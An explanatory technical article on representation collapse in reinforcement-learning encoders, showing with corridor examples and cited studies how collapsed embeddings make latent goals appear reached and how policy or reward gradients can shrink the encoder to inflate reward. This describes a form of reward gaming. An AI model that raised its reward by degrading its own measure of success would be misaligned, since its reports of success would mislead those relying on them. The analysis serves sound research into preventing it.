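# Representation collapse that makes latent goals trivially satisfiable

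## What are latent goals, and what is representation collapse?

Representation collapse is a failure of neural networks that compress observations, such as camera images, into vectors of numbers. A collapsed network gives the same or nearly the same vector for inputs that differ in ways that matter. This is especially harmful in systems that decide whether they have finished a task by measuring the distance between the vectors for the present situation and the desired one. Collapse makes that distance small almost everywhere.

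Many of these systems come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts in a real or simulated environment) learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Traditionally, an expert writes the reward for each task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives a game score and a distance to a target as typical examples.

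### Goals as embeddings

A handwritten reward has to be computed from variables. Rewarding a robot arm for pushing a cup onto a mark, for example, requires the cup's coordinates, but a camera supplies only pixels. One alternative is to give the agent a photograph of the finished arrangement and reward it for making the scene match. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images works badly as a measure of the match. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) reject it in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* because similar configurations of the world can look extremely different as images. Dimming the lights changes almost every pixel without moving the cup, so it can produce a larger difference than moving the cup a few centimetres off the mark, which leaves most pixels the same.

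Designers therefore put a network between the camera and the comparison. The encoder $f$ maps an observation $o$ to a vector $f(o)$, its embedding or latent state. The goal image $o^*$ goes through the same encoder, and the result $f(o^*)$ is the latent goal. The latent-distance reward is then

$$r = -\lVert f(o) - f(o^*) \rVert,$$

which rises towards zero as the current embedding approaches the latent goal. Nobody has to write a rule about cups or marks, and one formula serves every goal that a user can photograph. Nair and colleagues trained their encoder as half of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Their agent drew random vectors from the latent space as practice goals and rewarded itself for approaching them. They also tried a version of the distance that weights some dimensions more heavily than others, and found that the plain Euclidean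 distance performed better.

An agent needs a test for whether it has reached a goal. Aubret and colleagues point out that when goals are continuous, two values are never exactly equal, so the test can't require an exact match. Instead, the agent usually counts the goal as reached when $\lVert f(o) - f(o^*) \rVert < \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a success threshold. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Steccanella and Jonsson, 2022) uses a test of this form to identify states close to a goal. It trains the embedding so that distance approximates the smallest number of actions between two states, which means $\varepsilon$ can be read as a number of actions. If the distance has no such unit, a threshold of 0.5 may be strict or far too lax, depending on how widely the encoder spreads its embeddings.

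An agent can use the latent distance during learning or when choosing actions. The system of Nair and colleagues uses it during learning, in the reward that trains a policy. At test time, the policy takes the latent goal as an input and acts without search. A planner uses the distance when choosing actions. It needs a latent world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor of how actions change the embedding.

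*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image, proposes random sequences of actions, and uses the predictor to roll each sequence forward to a final embedding. It scores each sequence by the squared distance from that final embedding to the latent goal, then keeps the sequences with the smallest distances and samples new ones around them. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best plan, observes again and replans. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the planner cannot reduce the distance by altering the encoder. If the encoder has collapsed, it did so during training.

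An agent trained on a faulty distance learns a faulty policy. The fault also affects how a planner with the same encoder ranks its candidate plans, even if no goal appeared in training. Steccanella and Jonsson, for example, use a single embedding both to plan and to supply extra reward to standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

### Why a constant encoder minimises the loss

The encoder has to come from somewhere, and a popular way to train one is self-prediction: from the embedding of the present observation and the action taken, predict the embedding of the next observation. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family to which LeWorldModel belongs, rest on this idea. Its attraction is that the network need not redraw every leaf and shadow of the next image. With $g$ for the predictor, $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the self-predictive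 loss is

$$L(f, g) = \lVert g(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the transitions in the data. The encoder appears on both sides of the minus sign. In a model that predicts images the camera fixes the target; here the network under training produces its own target, and it can make that target easy. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let $f(o) = c$ for every observation $o$, and let $g(c, a) = c$ for every action $a$.
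2. Then $L = \lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$ on every transition, and no squared norm can be lower.

The argument holds for any environment, data or network size. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) contrast self-predictive learning with value learning, where an agent estimates its future reward. Value learning also trains each estimate on a later one, but its target includes the reward the agent actually receives. This ties the target to the environment, and the self-predictive loss has nothing equivalent.

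The loss also falls as the encoder approaches a constant. If every embedding shrinks to a tenth of its length and the predictor rescales its inputs and outputs to match, all prediction errors shrink tenfold and the loss falls a hundredfold, although the model predicts the world no better than before. An almost constant encoder can therefore have a loss near zero.

A non-constant encoder can also be an empty solution. If the encoder represents only a feature that never changes within an episode (one run of the task), such as the wallpaper behind the robot, and the predictor returns its input unchanged, the loss is again exactly zero. Embeddings vary between episodes, but all states within an episode share one embedding, wherever the robot has moved. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) examines JEPA training in a closely related setting, a cube-manipulation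 task with a random background image that stays fixed for each episode, and introduces the term "static collapse" for the failure it studies there.

Training may not reach a useless minimum even if one exists. Tang and colleagues describe idealised training dynamics that never reach it, but Maes and colleagues state that the prediction loss alone leads their model to collapse. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also warn of collapse when latent prediction lacks a grounding objective such as reward prediction, especially when visual distractions make the agent's value signal noisy.

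Every latent world model adds some mechanism to prevent collapse, according to *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026). The candidate mechanisms in the wider literature are stop-gradients and slow target networks, negative examples, variance and distribution penalties, image reconstruction, action prediction, reward and value prediction, and frozen pretrained encoders.

### Complete, dimensional and partial collapse

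*iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning representations for continuous control, formally defines complete and dimensional collapse. An encoder has completely collapsed when $f(o) = c$ for all observations $o$, which is the solution in the proof above. It has dimensionally collapsed when its embeddings are vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$ but span fewer than $d$ dimensions. For example, if an encoder has 512 outputs and each is a fixed multiple of one underlying number, its embeddings all lie on a line, and it can separate two states only if that number differs between them.

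Complete collapse is always a defect, but dimensional collapse may not be, because an encoder is often meant to find a description with fewer dimensions than the observation. For example, a puck's position on a table takes two coordinates, so an embedding that uses only two of its 512 dimensions can record it without loss. But two dimensions cannot continuously represent the angles of a robot arm's seven independent joints while keeping every posture distinct. Consistent with this, Scannell and colleagues found that dimensional collapse did not always hurt their agents, but could prevent them from learning the task in some of the more complex environments.

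Partial collapse is any case in which some distinctions between states vanish from the embedding while others remain. Dimensional collapse is one form of it. An encoder can also use all of its dimensions, with adequate variance in each, and still omit the one fact that a task depends on. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most existing safeguards regulate global statistics of the embeddings, such as variance, covariance and rank (the number of independent directions in use), and so can still allow a selective loss of information about what causes what in the environment.

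Some loss of distinctions is desirable, because a good encoder should merge situations that differ only in details irrelevant to the task. Echchahed and Castro use the example of a simulated car in a busy city, where driving depends on the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, but not on the colour of the buildings or the species of the roadside trees. If the encoder weighted every detail equally, the same traffic situation on two differently painted streets would have representations that were far apart, and a car that had reached the right place could fail to match its goal image because the weather had changed.

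Merging becomes a fault when a state $o_1$ satisfies the goal, another state $o_2$ does not, and $f(o_1) = f(o_2)$. Any reward, planning cost or threshold test computed from the embedding is then the same for both. Steccanella and Jonsson illustrate their method with a small grid world that shows how this depends on the goal. An agent has to pick up a key and open a door, and the state consists of its location and whether it holds the key. An embedding that kept only the location would be enough to verify the goal "be in the top left corner", but not "be at the door with the key", because an agent at the door would have the same embedding with or without the key. Even the colour of buildings matters once a passenger asks for the red house. Unless collapse is complete, judging whether an encoder is sound or collapsed therefore requires some idea of the goals that people will set for it.

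With a success threshold in place, the two embeddings only need to lie closer together than $\varepsilon$, not coincide exactly. This matters because an embedding can retain information that has almost no effect on distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) makes this point about object manipulation, where success depends on an object's position and orientation. A separate network may be able to read these quantities accurately from the embedding even though they barely change the latent distance. Strictly speaking, the encoder has not collapsed, since the embedding still contains the distinction, but a planner that uses only the distance gets little benefit from it.

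### The constant solution before latent world models

Researchers encountered the constant solution long before anyone planned with JEPAs. From around 1990, several explored the idea that the useful features of a sensory signal change slowly, because objects persist while the light on each receptor flickers. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, traces this principle to a 1989 description by Geoffrey Hinton. Slow feature analysis minimises the average squared rate of change of each output. In discrete time, this is a self-predictive loss whose predictor returns its input. A constant output would make this loss zero, so the method requires every output to have zero mean and unit variance. It also requires the outputs to be uncorrelated, because otherwise they could all reproduce the same slow signal. This was an early guard against what is now called dimensional collapse. Siamese networks,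 which pass two inputs through copies of one network and compare the results, had the same problem; *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) cites examples going back to 1993. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, warned that only pulling similar pairs together "will usually lead to a collapsed solution", since a constant network makes every distance zero. They added a term that pushes dissimilar pairs at least a set margin apart.

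## How does a collapsed encoder make a goal look reached?

For example, a robot stands in a corridor with five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and its goal is position 4. Its encoder is $f(x) = ax$, where $x$ is the robot's position and $a$ is a number learned in training. The robot counts the goal as reached when $|f(x) - f(4)| < 0.5$.

With $a = 1$, the five positions lie at distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the latent goal, and only position 4 passes the test. With $a = 0.1$, the distances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and every position passes, so a robot that has never left position 0 would report success. As $a$ falls, the false successes start close to the goal and spread outwards. Position 3 also passes at $a = 0.4$, position 2 joins it at $a = 0.2$, and the whole corridor passes below $a = 0.125$.

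At $a = 0.1$ the encoder still orders the positions correctly. A planner that only ranks states would still send the robot to the right, and a designer could repair the success test by lowering the threshold to 0.05. At $a = 0$ all five positions tie and no threshold helps. Any positive threshold accepts every position, and a threshold of zero accepts none, because the distance must be strictly below the threshold.

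Shrinking $a$ lowers the training loss whenever the predictor cannot be perfect. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right fails half the time. The best prediction is then half a position ahead, and it is always half a position off. The squared error is $(0.5a)^2$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 as $a$ shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If steps never fail, a perfect predictor has zero loss at every value of $a$, so shrinking $a$ does not lower the loss.

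### What collapse does to each kind of reward

Designers turn the latent distance into a reward or planning cost in several ways, and collapse affects these methods differently. The table gives the values for a robot at position 0 of the corridor.

| Quantity at position 0 | $a = 1$ | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance to the goal | −4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Thresholded success (1 if the distance is below 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
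| Progress reward for one step to the right | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Planning cost (squared distance) of a plan that ends here | 16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The reward is the negative distance to the goal in latent space, so it can never rise above zero. A completely collapsed encoder makes it zero in every state. The robot then gets the highest possible return whatever it does, so training cannot increase it, and a plot of reward against training time looks the same as a perfect agent's.

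Thresholded success is more fragile because shrinking alone can break it. At $a = 0.1$, the negative distance still increases toward the right end of the corridor, but the success signal is already 1 everywhere. If episodes end on success, they all end before the robot moves.

A progress reward is the reduction in distance from one step to the next. Under complete collapse, it is zero in every state. The value function, the network that estimates future reward, can then predict zero everywhere and be exactly right. Its error falls to the minimum, so its training looks successful even though the robot receives no reward. Shrinking the distances can also change the best behaviour. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each step the robot walks, to save its battery. At $a = 1$, walking the length of the corridor gives a progress reward of 4 and a penalty of 0.8. At $a = 0.1$,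 the progress reward falls to 0.4 but the penalty is still 0.8, so the robot does better to stand still.

Some systems replace distance with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing every embedding by ten leaves the angles, and so the similarity, unchanged. But if all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, a state far from the goal can still look close to it. For a corridor encoder $f(x) = (1, ax)$, the similarity between position 0 and the goal is 0.24 at $a = 1$ but 0.93 at $a = 0.1$, where the constant first output dominates both vectors. If the encoder gives the same nonzero vector for every state, the similarity is 1 everywhere.

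Complete collapse gives every action sequence the same cost, and the effect depends on how the planner uses that cost. In each round, the planner of Maes and colleagues samples 300 action sequences and centres the next round on the average of the 30 with the lowest cost. If all 300 costs are equal, the choice of 30 is arbitrary and the centre drifts at random. The planner ends with an arbitrary action sequence and a predicted cost of zero, the lowest possible.

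*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that averages its sampled sequences, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. Shrinking the representation can hurt this kind of planner even if the states stay in the same order. If the cost in the corridor is only the final distance, and the temperature (the number that divides the cost before the exponential) is 1, then at $a = 1$ a plan that ends at the goal gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of one that ends at position 0. At $a = 0.1$ the ratio falls to $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, unless the temperature is lowered to match. With complete collapse all the weights are equal, so samples centred on zero largely cancel out and the robot barely moves.

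### Latent goals in Atari games

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, recognised this problem in a training task of their own. Their method, SGI, trains an encoder on recorded play from Atari video games before the agent learns to score points. It combines three objectives:

- Self-prediction (S) takes its targets from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
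- Latent goals (G) train a value function for reaching embeddings chosen as goals.
- Inverse dynamics (I) infers which action led from one state to the next.

For the latent-goal objective, the program usually picks the embedding of a state up to 50 steps ahead and mixes in random noise. It sometimes swaps goals between examples, so that some of them come from a different trajectory. The reward is the change, from one step to the next, in

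$$d(z, g) = \exp(2\cos(z, g) - 2),$$

where $z$ is the current embedding, $g$ is the goal and $\cos(z, g)$ is their cosine similarity. This quantity is 1 when $z$ points the same way as $g$ and about 0.02 when it points the opposite way. The formula in the appendix subtracts the later value from the earlier one, which, taken literally, would pay the agent for moving away from its goal. This may be a slip in the notation, and it makes no difference under collapse, where the reward is zero with either sign.

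Schwarzer and colleagues note that if all embeddings became one constant vector, every reward would be 0, "allowing the task to be trivially solved". They suggest that computing the reward with the slower target network may add some stability, but still call the objective vulnerable. The noise in the goals doesn't prevent this trivial solution, because the reward compares two successive states with the same goal, and two identical embeddings are equally similar to any goal.

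To see what each objective contributed, they pretrained encoders with every combination of the three. Each agent then had 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. The table gives the median human-normalised score, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. It also records whether the embeddings showed signs of collapse during pretraining.

| Pretraining objectives | Median score | Signs of collapse |
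|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | – |
| S | 0.009 | yes |
| G | 0.060 | yes |
| S+G | 0.029 | yes |
| I | 0.411 | no |
| G+I | 0.512 | no |
| S+I | 0.629 | no |
| S+G+I | 0.679 | no |

Their evidence of collapse is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different states, tracked throughout pretraining. It indicated some collapse for S, G and S+G, but not for any combination that included inverse dynamics. Those three encoders were also the only ones with which the agent did worse than without pretraining. With self-prediction alone (S), it played barely better than at random. The 95% interval for its median score was 0.002 to 0.014, well below the 0.268 to 0.401 without pretraining. By contrast, the full combination's lead over S+I and G+I was not statistically significant.

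Collapse may not account for the whole drop. When the agent began learning a game, Schwarzer and colleagues cut the pretrained encoder's learning rate by a factor of 100 to protect what it had learned. This worked well for sound encoders but would have left a collapsed one little chance to recover. They also pretrained only one encoder per game for each combination, though they repeated the later training ten times.

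More varied embeddings did not always perform better. Adding self-prediction always pulled the embeddings closer together, yet it raised the median from 0.411 to 0.629 when inverse dynamics limited the damage. The full combination also outperformed G+I and I alone, although its embeddings were less varied than either's. Some of the closeness may come from the encoder discarding irrelevant differences, which is desirable.

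In the experiment, agents whose encoders showed signs of collapse played poorly. Schwarzer and colleagues reported game scores but did not measure apparent success on the latent goals, so the results do not show that the agents wrongly counted those goals as reached. The similarity figures also appear to describe a smaller projection of the embedding, while the goals are defined in the encoder's full output. The claim that the collapsed encoders made the latent-goal task trivial is therefore an inference from the reward formula.

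### A graph search that merges similar states

A planner can also use a success threshold. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (Bagatella, Rolínek and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for mazes and similar puzzles, where the agent gets an image of the current level and a picture of the solved one. The encoder maps each image to a point on a sphere of radius 1 in 16 dimensions. The planner starts from the current embedding and uses a predictor to compute where each of five actions would lead. It expands the resulting points in the same way until one matches the embedding of the goal picture.

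Many routes lead to the same state, so the planner also discards any point that matches one it has already visited. Training pushes the embeddings of consecutive states at least a margin of 0.1 apart. For both kinds of match, the planner treats two embeddings as the same state if they lie within half that margin, which is an angle of about three degrees on this sphere.

Merging states helps a lot when the encoder is sound. Bagatella and colleagues tested a version that plans only once, at the start of a level. Merging raised the share of levels it solved from 27% to 43% in a maze game and from 31% to 76% in DigitJump, where the number on each square sets the length of the next jump. Without merging, the number of points to search grew too fast.

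With a collapsed encoder, the same rule would ruin the search. The paper gives a simplified and a detailed version of the algorithm, and the two would fail in opposite ways:

- The simplified version compares new points with the goal before it discards the ones it has visited. Under complete collapse, the first five points all match the goal, so the search returns a plan of one arbitrary action.
- The detailed version discards visited points first. All five new points match the starting point, so none is left to compare with the goal and the search has no plan to return.

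The same collapse can therefore make a goal look one step away or impossible to reach, depending on the order of two operations. After each action, the full system also compares the predicted embedding with the embedding of the new image and replans if they are more than half a margin apart. This check would not help, because a collapsed encoder would make the two embeddings match every time, even if the agent had walked into a wall.

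Bagatella and colleagues use two loss terms to prevent this. The margin term is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are consecutive embeddings and $\varepsilon$ is here the margin of 0.1. It equals 1 if the two embeddings coincide and falls to 0 once they are a full margin apart. The other term trains an inverse dynamics model to infer which of the five actions the agent took. The training data come from random play, in which all five are equally likely. If every pair of embeddings looks the same, the model can only guess, and its average loss cannot fall below $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$.

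The margin term alone does not prevent partial collapse. In the corridor, an encoder could map all even positions to one point and all odd positions to another, 0.1 away. Every step left or right would then move the embedding by the full margin, so the margin term would be zero. Prediction would also be perfect away from the end walls, because each step leads to the other point. Yet positions 0 and 2 would have the same embedding as the goal at position 4. The inverse dynamics model penalises this encoder, because steps left and right produce the same pair of embeddings.

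When Bagatella and colleagues removed the inverse dynamics model, the full planner's success rate fell from 91% to 38% in the maze game and from 100% to 23% in DigitJump. The predictor became less accurate, with the share of ten-step predictions that landed nearest to the correct embedding falling from 92% to 77% in the maze game and from 99% to 23% in DigitJump. The researchers do not attribute the planner's lower success to complete collapse, since they found that the margin term already helped to prevent it.

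### Planning without the anti-collapse term

*No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) tested the effect on planning by training LeWorldModel with and without its safeguard against collapse. The safeguard is a regulariser, an extra loss term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. The test task was TwoRoom, in which a dot must navigate two rooms joined by a door. Without the regulariser, the prediction loss fell to about zero and the planner reached the goal in 28.0% of episodes. With the regulariser, it reached the goal in 85.5%. Both figures are averages over three training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

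These percentages measure success in the environment. If they had measured success by latent distance instead, with a threshold that suited the healthy model, the collapsed model should have scored close to 100%.

The test is lenient, which may explain how a planner with a nearly flat cost function succeeded 28% of the time. Each goal is a state that occurred 25 steps later in a recorded trajectory, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it, so some goals are probably close to the start. How much this helps varies by task. Boylan and Hokamp also ran a random policy on a robot-arm task with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, and it succeeded in 52% of 50 episodes because many of them began almost solved. Without a random-policy score for TwoRoom, the 28% success rate is not evidence that the collapsed model had kept any useful information.

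A fairly small weight on the regulariser seems to be enough. Maes and colleagues varied the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 on a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the success rate stayed above 80% throughout.

Planning can also fail before the embeddings shrink to a single point. *UniJEPA* (2026), which describes another world model with a Gaussian regulariser, reports a planning success rate of 75.8% for the full model. Setting the regulariser's weight to zero reduced the embeddings to rank 3 and made planning fail. The low rank alone does not explain the failure, because planning also depends on whether those three directions carry the information the task needs.

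Terver and colleagues trained a world model on a two-room task with a randomised wall, using several loss terms to prevent collapse. The full model succeeded in 97% of episodes. Removing either the variance term or the covariance term lowered the success rate by about 50 percentage points. Removing the inverse dynamics term lowered it to 1%, even though the variance and covariance terms were still in place to keep the embeddings spread out.

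Terver and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. One plausible reading is that the encoder captured the wall's layout but not the agent's position. Differences between episodes would then satisfy the variance term, but the latent distance within an episode would stay close to zero wherever the agent stood.

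## Can an agent's own policy or reward training collapse its goal embeddings?

In most of the failures described so far, a self-supervised loss damaged the encoder, and the agent or planner then relied on the faulty distance. Many agents also train the encoder with the losses for their policy and value function. If that encoder also defines the reward, training can raise the reward by improving the agent's behaviour or by changing the encoder so that the same behaviour scores higher. The encoder could change in this way through the gradient of the reward, value learning, a policy that shares the encoder, or the data that the policy collects.

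### The gradient of a latent reward

Let $\theta$ be the encoder's weights, $s$ the current observation and $g$ the goal image. Take the negative squared distance as the reward:

$$r_\theta = -\lVert \delta \rVert^2, \qquad \delta = f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(g).$$

If $J(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_\theta(s)$ with respect to the weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta = -2\,\bigl(J(s) - J(g)\bigr)^\top \delta.$$

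A small step of size $\eta$ up this gradient changes the weights by $\eta \nabla_\theta r_\theta$. To first order, the squared distance then changes by

$$2\,\delta^\top \bigl(J(s) - J(g)\bigr)\, \eta \nabla_\theta r_\theta = -\eta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta r_\theta \rVert^2,$$

which is never positive. Unless the gradient is zero, the two embeddings move closer together, although $s$ and $g$ are the same images as before and the agent has done nothing.

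In the five-position corridor, with $f(x) = ax$, the robot at position 0 and the goal at 4, the reward is $-16a^2$ and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-32a$. With $\eta = 0.01$, each gradient step multiplies $a$ by 0.68. Starting from $a = 1$, one step raises the reward from −16 to about −7.4. After six steps, the distance between the robot's and goal's embeddings is about 0.4, below the success threshold of 0.5, although the robot is still at position 0.

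Whether training follows this gradient depends on the algorithm. Suppose the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reward share the weights $\theta$, and let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the total reward on a trajectory $\tau$. The gradient of the expected total is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\bigr].$$

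The term with the logarithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, while the other term changes only how the reward scores that behaviour. Ordinary policy-gradient methods omit this second term because they treat the reward as a number from the environment. Q-learning trains a value function $Q$ towards a target, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and holds that target constant. Both methods therefore block the direct gradient by default.

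The gradient returns if a designer trains the policy by differentiating imagined rewards through a latent world model and lets the same update change the encoder. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes JEDI, a world-model agent that avoids this differentiation by training its policy with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that needs only the values of the rewards. This choice was made to save computation, since differentiating the rewards would have required gradients through many steps of a diffusion model. There appears to be no published experiment that trains the encoder with the direct gradient and measures the resulting collapse, so the derivation is the only evidence for this danger so far.

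### Value learning with rewards from the encoder

Ordinary rewards make value learning depend on the environment, but a latent-distance reward weakens that dependence. If the embeddings collapse completely, as in the corridor, the value loss can fall to zero whatever the robot does.

If the designer doesn't detach the reward (treat it as a constant), the value loss can push the encoder towards collapse, because gradient descent moves the target towards the prediction as well as the prediction towards the target. A new value network usually predicts values near zero, and the reward is a negative distance, so the encoder can reduce the error by shrinking the distances.

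Detaching the reward removes this push, but a constant encoder is still a stationary point of the value loss. Its rewards and predicted values are all zero, so the loss has no gradient. An encoder that becomes constant for some other reason can therefore stay constant.

A slow copy of the encoder doesn't break this loop, because the copy follows the trained encoder. Schwarzer and colleagues compute the latent-goal reward with such a copy, moving each of its weights 1% of the way toward the trained encoder's value at each update. The copy therefore absorbs about 63% of a lasting change within 100 updates, and their pretraining runs for more than 200,000. Their encoder trained only on latent goals showed signs of collapse. This is consistent with the loop, but they did not test a reward from a fixed encoder for comparison, so the cause remains uncertain.

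*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence that control losses can collapse an encoder. The robot learns from demonstrations with observations but no actions or rewards. A reward network learns to score transitions in the demonstrations higher than the robot's own, and a value network estimates future reward. Both networks take the encoder's embeddings as input, but normally only a self-predictive loss trains the encoder. For comparison, the researchers trained the encoder on the reward and value losses too, in a simulated block-pushing task. At every update, they rescaled the gradients from these two losses to the size of the self-predictive gradient.

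In four of five runs, the embeddings of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training. This never happened in the standard version. During the collapse, the reward network could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts and gave no learning signal. The average number of successes over training fell from 244 to 100, and the three runs that stayed collapsed longest had almost no successes.

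The experiment does not separate the effects of the two losses. The value loss is perhaps the likelier cause, because the reward network is trained to widen the gap between the scores of demonstrations and attempts, which requires embeddings that differ. The rescaling may also have made the collapse harder to escape, because the self-predictive gradient is close to zero near a constant encoder and the other gradients shrink with it. The learned reward is not a distance to a goal, so the result applies to latent-distance rewards only by analogy. With a latent goal, the collapse would not only have removed the reward signal, as it did here, but also have made the goal appear to have been reached.

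### Policy gradients in a shared encoder

A policy can damage the measure of its own performance even when the reward comes from the environment. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied this in soft actor-critic. In this algorithm, a critic network estimates the value of each action, and an actor network, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. When both networks work from images, they usually share the image-processing layers.

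Yarats and colleagues tested agents on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. They first let the gradients of the actor, the critic and a variational autoencoder all train the shared encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than one whose encoder learned from the autoencoder alone. The researchers found that both the random noise a variational autoencoder adds to its embeddings and the actor's gradient caused these problems. Blocking the actor's gradient improved results considerably.

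They explain that when the actor's loss updates the shared layers, it also changes the critic used in that loss. The loss measures the mismatch between the policy and the critic's ratings, so it can fall because the policy improves or because the ratings shift to match the policy. Collapse would make the two easy to match, because if every state had the same embedding, the critic would give each action the same rating in every state, and one fixed distribution over actions could fit those ratings everywhere.

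Yarats and colleagues showed that policy gradients can harm a shared encoder and the critic that depends on it. They did not report a collapse, and their agents had no latent goals. The same gradients could plausibly collapse a goal embedding, since a latent reward computed from the shared encoder would change along with the critic.

*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes blocking the actor's gradient from the encoder as standard practice in most later work. Some recent goal-conditioned agents, whose policies take a goal as input, block other losses too. *MSPR* (2026) blocks both the actor's loss and the critic's. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the goal encoder with the value loss but blocks the planner and policy losses. One of its policies learns to output a subgoal's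 embedding, using a loss equivalent to a weighted squared error. Without the stop-gradient on the target embedding, the encoder could minimize that loss by mapping every input to the same embedding, as in self-prediction.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) instead trains the goal encoder jointly with the policy. The policy learns to reproduce recorded actions, which the encoder cannot change. If different goals call for different actions in the same state, a constant encoder does badly, so this loss resists complete collapse. The encoder can still merge some goals. In the corridor, a robot at position 0 must step right whether the goal is position 1 or position 4, so the encoder can give both goals the same embedding there. This is harmless if the embedding is used only to choose actions, but the embedding would be a poor basis for testing whether the robot has reached its goal.

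What an encoder represents can also change late in training. *BeJEPA* (2026), a model of humanoid movement, trains a single encoder with two losses, one for predicting physical change and one for predicting long-term behaviour. The physical loss seems to shape the embedding early, while the behavioural loss dominates its later refinement. Neither loss is a policy gradient, but the result suggests that a check for collapse early in training may be a poor guide to the final encoder.

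### A policy that narrows the training data

A policy can also affect the encoder without sending it any gradient, because the policy determines which observations the encoder is trained on. Suppose the corridor robot has only visited positions 0 and 1. The encoder $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ separates these two positions but gives positions 1 to 4 the same embedding. No loss computed on the robot's observations can detect this fault. With position 4 as the goal, the robot gets the highest possible reward at position 1. Going further would not increase its reward, so it never collects the observations that would correct the encoder.

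Nair and colleagues anticipated a related problem, that an improving policy may reach states the encoder has never seen, whose embeddings are then arbitrary. They therefore kept training the encoder on a mixture of images from random behaviour and from the policy. In a separate test, they skipped pretraining and trained the encoder every 3,000 steps on all the images the policy had observed. The agent still learned well, and much better than one with an untrained encoder. The data therefore did not narrow enough to stop learning, although the test used an easier version of the pushing task and keeping all the old images probably helped. *GoalLadder* (2025) also computes a latent-distance reward with an encoder trained on the agent's observations, and it relies on those observations being diverse. None of this work demonstrates collapse through narrow data, though it remains possible in principle.

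Exploration can counter the narrowing. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (Gallouédec and Dellandréa, 2022) trains the encoder while the agent explores, and chooses goals mainly from sparse regions of the latent space. The agent travels to each goal through a series of subgoals, then explores from there. This works only while the encoder separates states. The agent counts a subgoal as reached when the latent distance is below a threshold, and the method drops subgoals that are closer together than that. If the encoder collapsed completely, the method would drop the whole path of subgoals, and the agent would count the final goal as reached almost at once. It would then explore at random from near its starting point, which would narrow the data further.

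### Remedies and their costs

Detaching the reward adds almost no overhead and stops its gradient from reaching the encoder directly, but other losses can still change the encoder and therefore the reward. If the policy learns by differentiating through imagined rewards, cutting the gradient at the reward would also remove the policy's learning signal. In that case, the designer has to let the gradient pass through to the actions and exclude the encoder's weights from the update.

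Yarats and colleagues found that blocking the actor's gradient slows the encoder's learning. To compensate, they updated the image-processing layers of the target critic (a slowly updated copy of the critic) faster than its other layers. They argue that the critic's gradient alone can still give the encoder information about the task, because soft actor-critic derives the policy from the critic's ratings.

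Blocking every control loss, as Han and colleagues do, protects the encoder from all of these gradients but gives it no direct information about which details the task needs. Blocking also does not guarantee a rich embedding. On a real robot, their encoder avoided complete collapse but used only about a dozen effective dimensions out of 512.

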